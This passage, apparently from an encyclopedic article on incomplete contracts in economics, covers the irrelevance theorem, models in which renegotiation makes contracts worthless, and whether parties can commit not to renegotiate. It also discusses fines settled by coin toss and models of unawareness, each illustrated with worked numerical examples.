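They do check one of the literature's main applications, the model of a buyer and a seller who both invest before trading one of several possible goods. In that model, the buyer's values for the goods, ranked from highest to lowest, provide as much information about the buyer's investment as the whole state does. The ranked costs do the same for the seller's investment. Knowing which good ranks highest adds no information about either investment, so the best contract doesn't need to depend on it and can be welfare-neutral.

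But this amounts to assuming unidentified effort, which is convenient in a model but doubtful for real research. A careful search and a careless one can produce drugs of equal value, yet features of the drugs may indicate which search was careful. Parties who could describe those features in advance would want to use them in the contract.

Theorists who left such signs out of their models still cannot attribute the gaps in their contracts to indescribability. They could put the signs back in, but Tirole doubts that this would require a new kind of theory. Being unable to describe a sign has the same effect as receiving a less informative one, which standard contract theory has long studied. Maskin and Tirole also warn that a loss from indescribability would not by itself justify considering only simple contracts, such as those that just assign ownership.

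### Private information

All of these examples assume that both parties know the same facts when they sign and when they trade. They also assume that the parties assign the same probabilities to the states, though Maskin and Tirole conjecture that the theorem would hold even if the parties openly disagreed about them.

Kunimoto's 2010 paper extended the theorem to facts that become private only after signing, such as a production cost that only the seller later learns. His 2008 paper showed that indescribability can matter when the parties have different information both when they sign and when they trade.

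Neither result covers parties who have different information when they sign but the same information by the time they trade. The 2010 paper argued that private information at signing is necessary for indescribability to matter among rational parties. That can be true only where the theorem's other conditions hold, because in the work-or-shirk example neither party has private information at signing and the employer still loses 3.

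## Segal, Hart and Moore: with many possible trades, a contract adds almost nothing

The irrelevance theorem assumes that the parties can commit not to renegotiate. Segal (1999), in *Complexity and Renegotiation*, dropped that assumption. In his model, a buyer and a seller will trade one of n possible products, only one of which will turn out to be efficient. As n grows, the outcome under any contract they could write approaches the outcome under the null contract, in which they sign nothing and bargain once the state is known. The modellers whom Maskin and Tirole had criticised could now derive the absence of a contract, which they had previously assumed.

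### Inefficient widgets as threats

A simplified version of the model, with invented numbers, illustrates the problem. The efficient widget is worth 100 to the buyer. It costs the seller 40 to make, or 20 if her research succeeds. The other widgets are all inefficient. Some are gold-plated, which makes them worth slightly more to the buyer but much more expensive to make. The rest are cheap imitations, which cost less to make but are worth much less. Both parties can see every widget's value and cost, but a court can see only which widget the seller delivers.

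| Widget | Value | Cost | Surplus | Midpoint of value and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap imitation | 65 | 15 | 50 | 40 |
| Efficient, research succeeded | 100 | 20 | 80 | 60 |
| Efficient, research failed | 100 | 40 | 60 | 70 |
| Gold-plated | 105 | 55 | 50 | 80 |

The parties always end up trading the efficient widget. If the contract prescribes anything else, they renegotiate and split the gain equally. Under the null contract they split the whole surplus, so the seller gets 30 if her research fails and 40 if it succeeds. She receives only 10 of the 20 that success adds to the surplus, so she spends too little on research.

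A fixed price would work if a court could tell which widget is the efficient one. The seller would then be sure to receive 60 for that widget, so she would earn 20 after a failure and 40 after a success, and would keep the full gain of 20. Because a court cannot tell, the contract has to let somebody choose.

Suppose the contract sets a price of 60 and lets the buyer choose the widget, and the research has failed. The efficient widget would give him 40. He demands a gold-plated one instead, which would leave him with 45 and the seller with 5. Switching to the efficient widget adds 10 to the surplus, which they split evenly, so he ends up with 50 and she with 10. Had the research succeeded, the switch would have added 30 and she would have ended up with 20. Success is worth 10 to her, the same as if they had signed nothing. Letting the seller choose doesn't help, because she can threaten to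 deliver a cheap imitation, and success is again worth 10 to her.

The same arithmetic works for any widget. Let S be the surplus from the efficient widget. If the contract prescribes a widget with value v and cost c at a price p, then after renegotiation the buyer has

v − p + ½[S − (v − c)] = ½S + ½(v + c) − p,

and the seller has the rest of S. The buyer therefore wants the contract to prescribe a widget with a high midpoint between value and cost, and the seller wants one with a low midpoint. It makes no difference to either of them whether that widget is efficient. This is awkward for anyone designing a contract, because the efficient widget's midpoint is neither the highest nor the lowest.

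### From two widgets to a thousand

With only two widgets, the parties can still reach the first best. One contract that works lets the buyer choose between two procedures:

- The buyer picks a widget at a price of 70, and the seller may cancel the order at no charge.
- The seller picks a widget at a price of 60.

If the inefficient widget is a cheap imitation, the buyer uses the first procedure and orders the efficient widget. The seller earns 30 if her research failed and 50 if it succeeded. If the inefficient widget is gold-plated, the buyer can do no better than the second procedure, in which the seller picks the efficient widget and earns 20 or 40. (He could order the gold-plated widget under the first procedure, but she would cancel, and they would return to an equal split.) In both cases, successful research adds 20 to her payoff.

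This stops working when there are many widgets. In a critical disagreement, the seller reports that her research succeeded, the buyer reports that it failed, and they agree about everything else. The way the contract settles this disagreement limits how much she can gain from success. If the contract cancels the trade or prescribes some other widget, the midpoint that matters is the same whoever is telling the truth, so the response can't reward her. To reward her, the contract has to prescribe the widget they disagree about. There is a critical disagreement for every widget that might be efficient and every combination of gold-plated widgets and imitations among the others.

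The contract can't give the right response to all of them. Suppose all n widgets start with a midpoint of 40, as imitations do, and their midpoints rise to 80 one at a time. Each step takes one widget's midpoint through the range from 60 to 70, where the efficient widget's midpoint lies. The buyer therefore gains at least as much from that step as the extra reward the contract would give the seller for successful research on that widget. But over all n steps the buyer can gain at most A = 40, because the contract prescribes only one widget and no midpoint has risen by more than 40. As n grows, this fixed maximum is spread over more steps.

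It need not spread it evenly. If each inefficient widget is equally likely to be gold-plated or an imitation, states with similar numbers of each are the most common, so the contract should be most sensitive there. At the extreme, the whole of A would go to the step at which gold-plated widgets become the majority. A given widget would then matter only if the other n − 1 were evenly split, just as one vote decides an election only if the other votes are tied. If every widget is equally likely to be the efficient one and n is odd, the most that any contract can add to the seller's expected reward for success is

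A × C(n − 1, (n − 1)/2) / 2ⁿ⁻¹,

where C(n − 1, (n − 1)/2) is the number of ways to choose half of the other n − 1 widgets. The seller already gets 10 without a contract and needs another 10 to invest efficiently.

| Number of widgets | Bound as a share of A | Most the contract can add | Seller's reward for a success worth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.25 | 9.8 | 19.8 at most |
| 101 | 0.08 | 3.2 | 13.2 at most |
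| 1,001 | 0.025 | 1.0 | 11.0 at most |

Segal proved the convergence for every long-term contract whose terms depend on messages from the parties, so a better-designed message game would not prevent it. The calculation assumes that the parties are risk-neutral and that no outsider collects the fines.

The convergence is slow, however. Making the bound ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many widgets, and with 11 widgets the bound is only just tight enough to rule out the first best. The result that a contract adds "almost nothing" applies to very complex environments, and a buyer choosing among a dozen possible products may not be in one.

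### When the first best survives

The argument works only if some inefficient widgets are gold-plated and others are imitations. If all the inefficient widgets are gold-plated, the contract can let the seller choose which widget to deliver at a fixed price of 60. Threatening to deliver a gold-plated widget would only hurt her, so she delivers the efficient one and keeps the full return on her research. If all the inefficient widgets are imitations, the contract can safely let the buyer choose.

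The parties can also reach the first best when both kinds exist, provided they know how many of each there will be. Suppose that exactly 500 of 1,001 widgets will be gold-plated. The contract lets the buyer draw up a shortlist of 501 widgets and lets the seller deliver any of them for 60. The buyer lists the 500 gold-plated widgets and fills the last place with the efficient one. The seller picks the widget on the list with the lowest midpoint, which is the efficient one. In the general case the contract fails because nobody knows in advance how long the shortlist should be.

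A shortlist of 501 products is implausible, since somebody would have to describe each one well enough for a court to recognise it. Segal also addresses this problem, showing that the result extends to a broader class of environments when trades are costly to describe, both in advance and after the state is known. If the parties can describe only a few widgets once the state is known, they cannot use a procedure that sorts hundreds of them.

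### Is indescribability to blame after all?

Segal's main result doesn't depend on the parties being unable to describe the widgets. His contracts may describe all n widgets in as much detail as the parties like, and they still add almost nothing. Even a drawing of every widget at signing wouldn't help, because the court still couldn't tell which drawing showed the efficient one. Maskin and Tirole therefore class the models of Segal and of Hart and Moore as complete-contract models, with so many constraints that the best complete contract is no contract at all. This doesn't contradict the irrelevance theorem, which only compares parties who can describe the future with parties who can't and doesn't imply that contracts work well for either.

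Segal's extension to costly descriptions gives indescribability a different role from the one it had in the older literature. Maskin and Tirole let the parties be ignorant when they sign but assume that they can describe the actions later. In Segal's extension, later descriptions are costly too, an assumption that fits complex software better than coal.

Being unable to describe widgets in advance can also matter when the parties can renegotiate and the widgets are not all alike. Suppose that one widget has a 90% chance of being the efficient one. If the parties could describe it, they would order it at a fixed price, and the seller would keep the whole return on her research 90% of the time. Without a description, they would need a procedure that sorts widgets by their midpoints, which is nearly useless with a thousand widgets. The common-sense explanation for gaps in contracts is therefore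 partly right here, but only because renegotiation disables the mechanisms that would otherwise replace a description.

A contract can also add nothing when the possible trades are simple. The seller and buyer of the earlier example, who spend 25 and 9 in the first best, trade a single good, but each one's spending benefits the other. Suppose they can renegotiate and their contract orders the trade with probability x. Without a contract, the seller gets half of the value her research adds to the good. With one, she gets only (1 − x)/2 of it, because the buyer is already entitled to the good with probability x. The same holds for the buyer's spending, which lowers the seller's costs. The best choice of x is therefore zero, and the surplus falls from 44 back to 35.5. Hausch and Che proved that in such cases the null contract may be the best available.

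### Threats that would hurt the person who makes them

In *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts*, Hart and Moore answered Maskin and Tirole with a model much like Segal's. The parties trade one widget, which has many possible versions. Nobody knows in advance which version will be efficient, and the parties can't rule out renegotiation. Contracts again perform poorly as the number of versions grows.

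Lyon and Rasmusen (2001), in *Option Contracts and Renegotiation in Complex Environments*, objected that this result depends on an unstated assumption that one party can extort money by threatening an inefficient action that would hurt both.

Suppose a gold-plated widget is worth 95 to the buyer and costs the seller 65 to make. At a price of 60, it would leave him with 35, compared with 40 from the efficient widget, and leave her with a loss of 5. The midpoint between its value and its cost is 80, so the usual assumption of an equal split predicts that he can order it, renegotiate and end up with 50. But if she refuses to renegotiate, he does better by switching to the efficient widget himself. She therefore has no reason to pay him to switch unless he can't withdraw the order or she believes that he won't.

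Lyon and Rasmusen show that without such threats, a simple "buyer option" contract reaches the first best even when the environment is extremely complex. Under this contract, the buyer selects the version and decides whether to accept delivery. In *Buyer-Option Contracts Restored* (2004), Lyon and Rasmusen compare several ways to model a buyer who proposes something inefficient to improve his bargaining position. Under the approach they favour, the same kind of contract solves the hold-up problem in recent models of the foundations of incomplete contracts.

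This seems right about empty threats, but some threats are credible. The gold-plated widget in the first table is worth 105 to the buyer, so he prefers it if he can have any widget for 60. The seller then has good reason to pay him to take something else. How much of the hold-up problem remains depends on how many inefficient widgets are attractive to one side at the contract price.

### Evans: a standing offer and an unwritten understanding

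Evans (2005), in *Simple Efficient Contracts in Complex Environments*, a working paper that became Evans (2008), challenged a different assumption of Segal's, that the parties always split the gain from renegotiation the same way, whatever has happened before. Evans models renegotiation as a series of offers and replies that can go on indefinitely, and finds that a contract already in force usually leaves more than one possible outcome.

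His contract is short. The buyer pays a deposit and names a widget and a price once he knows the state, so nobody has to describe a widget in advance. The seller then has an option to produce that widget at that price, which never expires. The buyer gets his deposit back when she produces something.

Suppose the seller has spent 5 on research, the efficient amount, but the research has failed, so the efficient widget costs 40 to produce. The buyer is supposed to name that widget at a price of 45, which covers both of her costs. If he does, she produces it. If he names 41 instead, she holds out. They then bargain over 70, the surplus of 60 plus his deposit of 10, and an equal split gives him 35. Had he named 45, he would have kept 55 and recovered his deposit, for a total of 65. But if she skimped on research, he names a price that covers only her production cost, and she produces at that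 price. She can't gain by skimping, and he keeps everything beyond her costs, so both invest efficiently.

The seller can hold out in one case and give in in the other under the same contract because each response is optimal if both parties expect it. If the buyer is sure that she will produce at the next opportunity, he rejects any higher price, so she gains nothing by waiting. If he is sure that she will wait, he accepts one. The contract allows both expectations, and the parties' past conduct determines which one prevails. Ordinary bargaining models with no contract in force often have only one possible outcome, and Evans argues that the earlier papers wrongly assumed the same of renegotiation.

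The contract also requires much less foresight than a number-based contract. The parties need to know which investments they want and roughly the most those investments could cost, but not the payoffs in every state. The same contract works for many cost functions and many divisions of bargaining power. With equal bargaining power and little discounting of the future, a deposit of about twice the seller's investment is enough. If the expected surplus is more than twice the cost of both investments, the parties don't need a deposit.

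But the contract has other equilibria, including bad ones. Evans replies that when the parties make their deal, they also agree informally on how they will behave, and that this agreement holds because neither gains by departing from it. He cites evidence that customers and employees do take past costs into account when they bargain. This makes efficiency possible, but only by moving the important terms into an understanding that no court will enforce, so a lawyer would call the written agreement incomplete. Serrano (2004) adds that if every equilibrium must be good, contracts that leave the trading decision to the parties fail when they go beyond the limits that Eric Maskin and John Moore had derived for renegotiation, because bad equilibria appear.

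Indefinite delay is also unrealistic for some products, such as costumes for a play that opens in June. For these cases, Evans offers a contract with no bad equilibria, but it requires the parties to invest one after the other. The earlier example, in which each party's spending benefits the other, shows how it works:

1. The contract initially gives the buyer the right to name the good and the price. He spends 9 on the seller's input.
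2. He then names a sum for which she can buy that right from him.
3. If she buys it, she will spend 25 on research, make the good for 12 and charge him 90, which leaves her with 53. He can therefore ask for 53.

He ends up with 53 − 9 = 44, the entire first-best surplus, compared with the total of 35.5 that the two parties got under the null contract. A payment at signing can divide the surplus differently. In this example, the bleak result depends on the two parties investing at the same time.

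### Making false challenges expensive

Evans goes further in a later paper, *Mechanism Design with Renegotiation and Costly Messages* (2006), published in revised form as Evans (2012). He observes that real messages cost something, if only the time it takes to attend a hearing. He proves that any positive cost, however small, removes almost all the limits that renegotiation places on contracts between two parties. The result requires that the outcome the parties want be efficient, that payments be bounded, and that, for any two states that call for different outcomes, some pair of actions separate them. The usual buyer-seller models automatically meet this last condition.

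Renegotiation protects a party who lies. Unless an outsider collects the fine for a false challenge, punishing one party rewards the other. Evans deters false challenges with the prospect of a tedious procedure. The seller reports the state, and the buyer may challenge her report. If he does, she pays him a large sum. She can then accept a default outcome, which ends the matter, or ask for another hearing, up to a maximum number. Evans sets the default so that she prefers to accept it at once if she lied, and to sit through all the hearings if she told the truth.

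Suppose that there can be 500 hearings, that each costs her 1, and that the buyer must reimburse her 0.9 each time. If he challenges a truthful report, the hearings would cost him 450 and her 50. They will settle immediately to save the 500, and if they split that saving equally, each gets 250. He is then 200 worse off than if there were no prospect of hearings, and she is 200 better off. If the sum she pays him for a challenge is well below 200, he won't challenge a truthful report. If each hearing cost a tenth as much, the contract would need ten times as many to have the same effect.

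The theorem undermines Segal's result as a claim about what is possible in principle, since it covers models like his and requires only that the cost be above zero. It is less persuasive as a description of contracts people might sign. Evans points out that many contracts provide for slow and expensive arbitration, but a judge might well strike out a clause requiring 500 pointless hearings. The proof also needs each hearing to have a fixed date after which it is too late to settle and save its cost. Evans acknowledges that a stricter and common definition of renegotiation would let the parties escape the hearings even then, so the threat of them would no longer work.

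## Whether parties can bind themselves not to renegotiate

Segal, Hart and Moore, and Evans all allow the parties to replace their contract whenever both would gain from it. Maskin and Tirole doubt that rational parties would leave themselves this freedom, and this is the first point on which the two sides disagree. If the parties can bind themselves not to renegotiate, the irrelevance theorem holds as long as its other conditions are met, and the result that contracts add almost nothing in complex settings doesn't apply. If they can't, the mechanism needs a different kind of fine.

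### How renegotiation undoes a fine

The good in the earlier example is worth 90 to the buyer and costs the seller 12 to make. In the mechanism, a party who faces a challenge pays the challenger 100, and a challenger who fails pays 200 to an outsider. But once a challenge has failed, both parties would gain by cancelling the payment to the outsider and dividing the 200 between themselves.

Suppose the buyer truthfully reports 90, but the seller challenges him anyway and names a price of 89. He accepts, as an honest buyer would, so her challenge fails and she owes the outsider 200. She and the buyer agree to keep the money instead, and she gives him half, which cancels the 100 he paid her when she challenged him. She has sold the good for 89 instead of 59, so she ends up with 77 instead of 47.

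A justified challenge fails too. Suppose the buyer falsely reports 70 and the seller challenges him by offering the good at 80. If he refuses, the contract rules out trade and requires each of them to pay the outsider 100. They can gain 278 by trading anyway and keeping the outsider's 200. If they split the gain equally, each ends up with 39. The buyer would end up with −90 if he accepted the offer, so he refuses.

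### Registration, arbitrators and informers

Hart and Moore concluded in 1988 that the parties' freedom to rescind a contract and negotiate a new one severely limits what a contract can do. Maskin and Moore's *Implementation and Renegotiation* (1999) characterised the rules that parties can still carry out when they cannot commit themselves not to renegotiate.

Maskin and Tirole ask why rational parties couldn't include an irrevocability clause, as people do in irrevocable trusts. The usual answer is that a court steps in only when somebody sues, so nobody stops two parties who both want to abandon their contract. Maskin and Tirole reply that the parties could register the contract publicly and play out the mechanism before an arbitrator. They point to similar arrangements in labour negotiations.

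The parties might instead leave the first contract in place and sign a second one that undoes it. A single enforcement authority could refuse to recognise the second contract. If there are several authorities, Maskin and Tirole propose a clause under which a party who produces evidence of a second contract collects a large penalty from the other party, and the second contract becomes unenforceable. The date of registration determines which contract takes precedence.

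With a penalty of 500, for example, a secret deal to split the outsider's 200 would bring each party 100, but either could then collect 500 by revealing it, so neither could trust the other enough to sign. The clause can even replace the arbitrator, provided a court can check afterwards which moves the parties made.

Hart pointed out a way around this. If the buyer and seller want to trade more than their contract allows, the seller can sell the extra units to a middleman, who sells them on to the buyer. The middleman has no earlier contract with either of them, so a ban on second contracts does not cover these sales. Maskin and Tirole answer that the contract could ban all later dealings with third parties. Such a ban would normally block legitimate business, so they would apply it only after someone had departed from the intended play. But a court would still have to work out which of a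 company's many sales belonged to the scheme.

Tirole sets out further doubts in an imaginary dialogue between a defender of incomplete-contract models and a critic. The defender argues that a court has no reason to block a voluntary trade that benefits everyone involved, even if the parties once agreed to forbid it. The defender adds that the court might be unable to tell such a trade from other desirable trades that nobody foresaw. The critic replies that courts send people to jail even though jail is wasteful by the time of sentencing, and that a court concerned for its reputation could likewise enforce a ban on renegotiation. The critic also objects that the defender is using "mysterious, unforeseen future trades" to bring back the assumption in dispute.

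By 2017, Hart had come to doubt his own side's position. He wrote that ruling out Maskin and Tirole's mechanisms requires assuming that both parties are risk-neutral, that they cannot use third parties, and that they can always renegotiate after any procedure has ended, for instance because there is no clear deadline. He called these assumptions strong and said he was not very comfortable with them.

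The assumption about deadlines matters because renegotiation takes time. Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1992), in *Renegotiation-Proof Implementation and Time Preferences*, discuss a seller who must invest 1.2 before anyone knows whether a good will be worth 1 or 2 to the buyer. The two values are equally likely, and the buyer can always refuse to buy. A single price earns the seller at most 1 on average, so she won't invest. Prices of 0.9 and 1.7, depending on the buyer's value, would earn her 1.3 on average.

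If the parties immediately replace every inefficient outcome, only contracts with a single fixed price survive renegotiation. But suppose that renegotiation takes at least one period and that the parties lose from delay. Rubinstein and Wolinsky show that they can then use any price rule that stays between the seller's and the buyer's valuations and never lowers the price when either valuation rises. The parties can write the threat of a delay into the contract, and the threat works because they lose the time before they can agree on something else. Evans's costly hearings work in a similar way.

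### What the law allows

Contract law supports Hart and Moore's view that parties cannot bind themselves not to renegotiate. According to Schwartz and Scott's *Limits of Contract Law* (2003), mandatory rules prevent parties from banning modifications or agreeing to penalties. Davis (2006), in *The Demand for Immutable Contracts*, says courts seem reluctant to enforce clauses that forbid modification, but notes that some prominent law and economics scholars think such clauses would sometimes benefit the parties.

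The rule against penalties may be a bigger problem for the mechanism than the rule about modifications. Courts could refuse to enforce Maskin and Tirole's reward for informers, as well as the fines of 100 and 200, which bear no relation to any loss. A complete contract is less vulnerable to this rule. A seller who does no research delivers a good worth 40 instead of 90, so making her pay 50 would only compensate the buyer, and it would be enough to make her do the research. If courts enforce compensation but not penalties, parties who can describe the good may therefore do better than parties who can't. The irrelevance theorem avoids this conclusion by assuming that the court enforces whatever the parties sign.

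Scott, in *The Law and Economics of Incomplete Contracts*, objects more broadly that the economists' mechanisms depend on perfect and costless enforcement. In practice, parties spend a great deal to enforce their agreements, and courts often lack the information to judge what the parties did.

Some researchers have proposed that legislators change these rules, but Schmitz (2005) warns against it in *Should Contractual Clauses that Forbid Renegotiation Always be Enforced?* A principal may write waste into a contract to reduce what she has to leave to the agent. For example, an employer might commit to scrapping a project that is still worthwhile, because the threat makes the employee cheaper to motivate. If the parties can renegotiate, she can't rely on that threat, and they reach the first best more often. Refusing to enforce a clause that forbids renegotiation can therefore be good for society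 even if both parties were rational and equally well informed when they signed it.

Hart does not think the law can explain the absence of these mechanisms for long. He argues that there are many smart judges, and that they would eventually understand and enforce the mechanisms if these solved the problem. He saw no movement toward this in the eighteen years after Maskin and Tirole's paper.

### Fining by coin toss

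Maskin and Tirole's other reply accepts that parties may renegotiate. Their Theorem 3 assumes that both parties are risk-averse, that they face no limit on payments to each other, and that they can describe a fallback such as "no trade" in advance. Under these conditions, a number-based contract can deliver the intended payoffs even if the parties renegotiate every inefficient outcome.

The contract must be efficient and must satisfy a stricter form of welfare neutrality, which requires it to set the same payments in any two states where renegotiation would lead to the same payments. With equal bargaining power, parties who start from "no trade" agree on a price halfway between value and cost. The price would therefore be 60 both for a good worth 100 that costs 20 and for one worth 90 that costs 30. Maskin's contract price, v + c − 43, meets the condition because it depends only on the sum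 of value and cost. Maskin and Tirole argue that the stricter condition excludes little in typical models, including an early version of Segal's.

Maskin replaces the fine with a coin toss. A seller whose challenge fails either pays the buyer a sum g or receives g from him, so a risk-neutral buyer has no reason to make a justified challenge fail. If the buyer is also risk-averse, the parties tilt the toss in his favour until he is indifferent to it.

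The seller must also choose her challenge with renegotiation in mind. If the buyer falsely reports 70, offering him the good at 80 no longer exposes the lie, because he can refuse and gain 39 by bargaining. She should offer it at 46 instead. A buyer who really valued the good at 70 would refuse, since he would gain 29 by bargaining and only 24 by accepting. The lying buyer gains 44 by accepting, more than the 39 he would get by bargaining, so he accepts and reveals his lie.

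The parties might still try to cancel the toss. Maskin suggests having a computer draw the result the moment the buyer presses a key to make his choice, which leaves no time to renegotiate afterwards. The seller would refuse to cancel the toss before a justified challenge, because without it the buyer might make her challenge fail. Before a false challenge, both would want to cancel it, and she would pay him something to do so. The sum g must be large enough for that payment to deter her from challenging falsely.

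### How large the bet must be

Maskin and Tirole say that the parties need to be only slightly risk-averse. Exponential utility, −e^(−ac) for an income of c, makes it possible to check what this involves. The number a measures risk aversion. A coin toss between +g and −g is as bad as a certain loss of L if

e^(aL) = ½(e^(ag) + e^(−ag)).

The table shows the value of g that makes the toss as bad for the seller as a certain fine of 200. The last column allows for renegotiation before a false challenge. If the parties equally split the gain from cancelling the toss, the seller escapes half of the punishment, so the toss must be as bad as a certain loss of 400 to leave a punishment of 200.

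| Risk aversion a | Payment to avoid a coin toss for 10 | g as bad as losing 200 | g if they may first cancel the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 269 | 469 |
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 654 | 955 |
| 0.0001 | 0.005 | 2,007 | 2,847 |

The claim is mathematically correct, since for any positive a, some g is large enough. But someone who would pay only half a cent to avoid a coin toss for 10 dollars must face a bet of more than 2,000 dollars over a good worth 90 dollars. The buyer must also be able to pay that sum, because he loses the toss half the time even if he has told the truth.

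Limited wealth therefore weakens the result considerably. If the parties can pay at most 1,000 and a is 0.0001, the harshest possible toss is only as bad as losing about 50 for certain. Wealthier people and companies could afford larger bets, but they also tend to mind a given bet less. Maskin and Tirole conjecture that very small penalties, combined with very slight risk aversion, would be enough, just as small penalties are enough in Theorem 1. But their proof of Theorem 3 uses large penalties.

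Hart raised another difficulty, which is insurance. The toss costs nothing on average, so a risk-neutral insurer could take it over for very little, and the fine would then deter nobody. Maskin and Tirole suggest that the parties keep the details of the randomising device, such as a computer program, to themselves, so that an insurer would have reason to fear that a customer knew the odds better than it did. But a company with many shareholders may need no insurer, because it already spreads its losses across people who each hold a small stake.

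Theorem 3 thus works best for parties who clearly dislike risk, can pay large sums and cannot pass the risk on. A small supplier may be unable to pay such sums, and a large corporation may hardly mind the risk.

### When renegotiation makes descriptions valuable

Even if renegotiation reduces what a contract can achieve, the parties' inability to describe states doesn't reduce it further under the conditions of Theorem 4. The contract must be efficient, must satisfy the stricter welfare neutrality and must not give either party the most that efficiency allows. The set of possible states must also be rich enough that any pattern of payoffs can occur with the actions relabelled in any way. If such a contract works despite renegotiation when the parties can describe the states, it also works when they can't. Maskin and Tirole admit that these assumptions are quite restrictive together.

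Theorem 5 points the other way. Stable ratios of the marginal utilities of money and unidentified effort, the two conditions that made welfare neutrality costless, are harder to satisfy once the parties can renegotiate. Maskin and Tirole's example has two states, with these payoffs for the first and second party:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| State A | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| State B | 0, 2 | 1, 0 |

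Each state also has a third, wasteful action, whose payoffs differ between the states. The parties want action 1 in both states to share risk. Without renegotiation, a mechanism can achieve this even if nobody can describe the actions, because the wasteful actions distinguish the two states.

With renegotiation, the parties would replace the wasteful action with action 1 in state A and with action 2 in state B, ending up with payoffs of 1 and 0 in both states. The states then differ only in that the second party has twice as much at stake in state B, which does not change anyone's choices. A mechanism can therefore no longer distinguish the states, so it cannot secure action 1 in both. Parties who can describe the actions can still secure it by writing a contract that requires action 1.

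Maskin and Tirole conclude that indescribability is more likely to matter when renegotiation is possible, because the parties can no longer use the threat of a wasteful outcome to get each other to tell the truth.

Tirole's research contract shows the same effect in a more familiar setting. In the earlier version, the firm paid 50 for an invention worth 100. Renegotiation would have done no harm, since an equal split also gives the research unit 50. But suppose achieving a chance of success e costs the unit (200/3)e^1.5 in effort. The firm then does best by offering a reward of about 67, which leads to a 44% chance of success.

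If the parties can describe the invention, they can write this reward into the contract, and there is nothing to renegotiate. If they can't describe it but can rule out renegotiation, the firm can promise to buy a technique for 67 or do without it. If they can do neither, the firm will refuse a working invention at 67, as if the research had failed, and then buy it for 50. Tirole proves that no other contract can give the unit more than half of the invention's value. The chance of success falls to 25%, and the expected surplus falls from 24.7 to 16.7.

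## Unawareness: parties who may be unable to forecast payoffs

Every version of the irrelevance theorem assumes that the parties know which payoffs are possible. Some economists object that people who cannot foresee an event may not be able to foresee its payoff either.

### Indescribable, suspected or never thought of

The owner of Hart's power plant could be ignorant of the ash in several ways. She might know roughly what impurities could cost her without being able to list them. The ash is then indescribable, and the theorem applies to her. *Courts of Law and Unforeseen Contingencies*, by Anderlini, Felli and Postlewaite, uses "unforeseen" in this sense, for events that the parties know are possible.

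She might instead suspect that coal could cause some problem she can't name. *Partial Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2019) develops a logic for people like her, who can reason about their own unawareness. The theorem covers her only if she can quantify her suspicion.

A party might also never have thought of the possibility. When Hart was planning his home, he did not foresee that city regulations might forbid the driveway where he wanted it. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, cite this example and add that of a doctor fifty years earlier who was unaware of AIDS. If someone had asked her what AIDS was, she would have known that she didn't know, but nobody asked and she never thought of it.

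### Forecasting a payoff without its cause

In *Unawareness and Contracts*, Zhao (2010) describes someone who can buy an umbrella, save the money or invest it in Haiti. The investment returns 10 if there is no revolution there and loses 100 if there is one. The umbrella is worth 5 if it rains and 6 if it doesn't. He has thought about rain but never about a revolution. What payoff does he expect from investing?

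Zhao describes several answers from the literature. One is that the investor takes the absence of a revolution for granted and expects a payoff of 10, so he invests. If the true chance of a revolution is 5%, the investment is worth only 4.5 on average, and he should have bought the umbrella. Another answer is that he thinks investing may bring either 10 or −100, though he can't say what would decide between them. He can then forecast payoffs much as Maskin and Tirole assume, at least if he can also attach probabilities to them.

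People often do forecast payoffs like this. A bank may know that one loan in fifty fails but not what will ruin the next borrower. But the bank relies on records of similar loans, and the buyer of a new kind of product has none. Tirole himself, quoted in *Incorporating Unawareness into Contract Theory* (Filiz-Ozbay 2011), called it a serious issue how parties could form probabilities over payoffs "when they cannot even conceptualize the contingencies." He also expected such parties to have different information when they sign, and Kunimoto found that indescribability can matter in that case.

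### A taste for flexibility

In 1979, David Kreps had already provided some support for Maskin and Tirole's assumption by studying people who choose a menu of options now and pick one item from it later. Suppose the plant's owner can install a boiler that burns coal, one that burns gas, or one that burns either. If she is willing to pay extra for the dual boiler, she must think that either fuel might turn out to be the better one.

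Kreps assumed that a person can rank all menus consistently and never prefers a menu to a larger one that contains it. He also assumed that options that add nothing to a menu still add nothing after the menu grows. He proved that such a person chooses as if she had a list of future states, with a payoff for every option in each state, and valued a menu by adding up the best payoff it offers in each state, weighted by the state's probability.

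Suppose the owner acts as if coal will be worth 10 or 2, with equal chances, and gas will be worth 6 either way. Each single-fuel boiler is then worth 6 to her. The dual boiler is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 6 = 8, so she will pay up to 2 more for it than for a single-fuel boiler. She doesn't need to know what could make coal a bad choice. Dekel and colleagues say that Kreps derives subjective states that represent unforeseen contingencies in the agent's mind.

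This helps Maskin and Tirole, but their contract requires more. The owner would make the same choices if she gave the first state a chance of only one quarter and valued everything in it twice as much, with the payoffs in the other state scaled down to match. Her choices reveal only the product of probability and payoff, unless a unit of money is worth the same to her in every state. The contract also requires two parties with matching forecasts, and Kreps's theorem is about one person.

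A preference for flexibility also shows only that someone suspects they may need it. An owner who has never imagined that coal could become a poor choice will pay nothing extra for the dual boiler. Piermont, an economist at Royal Holloway, argues that unawareness produces distinct patterns of choice and cannot be modeled as uncertainty, however complex.

### Why the usual model leaves no room for unawareness

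Economists usually model knowledge with a single set of states. In each state a person considers certain states possible, and she knows a fact if it holds in all of them. Some economists had tried to model unawareness this way by letting people fail to draw inferences. In one example, a dog barks if a man breaks in, and a cat howls if a dog breaks in. Sherlock Holmes hears neither and concludes that nobody broke in. Watson also hears neither, but still thinks a man, a dog or nobody could have broken in. He doesn't know that a man has broken in, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know it. But Dekel and colleagues show that in this model Watson is aware of exactly which event he is unaware of, which makes no sense.

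They then proved that the problem is general. Their proof uses three axioms, stated here for Hart and the driveway regulation:

- **Plausibility.** If Hart is unaware of the regulation, he does not know that it applies, and he does not know that he doesn't know.
- **KU introspection.** He never knows that he is unaware of this particular regulation, though he may know that he is unaware of something.
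- **AU introspection.** If he is unaware of the regulation, he is also unaware of being unaware of it.

The standard model adds necessitation: people know whatever is true in every state. If Hart is unaware of the regulation, then by AU introspection he is also unaware that he is unaware of it. By plausibility, he then doesn't know that he doesn't know he is unaware of it. But by KU introspection, it is true in every state that he doesn't know he is unaware of it, so by necessitation he must know that he doesn't. This is a contradiction, so Hart cannot be unaware of anything.

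In symbols, let Ω be the set of all states, U(E) the states in which he is unaware of an event E, K(E) those in which he knows E, and ¬ "not." Then

U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅.

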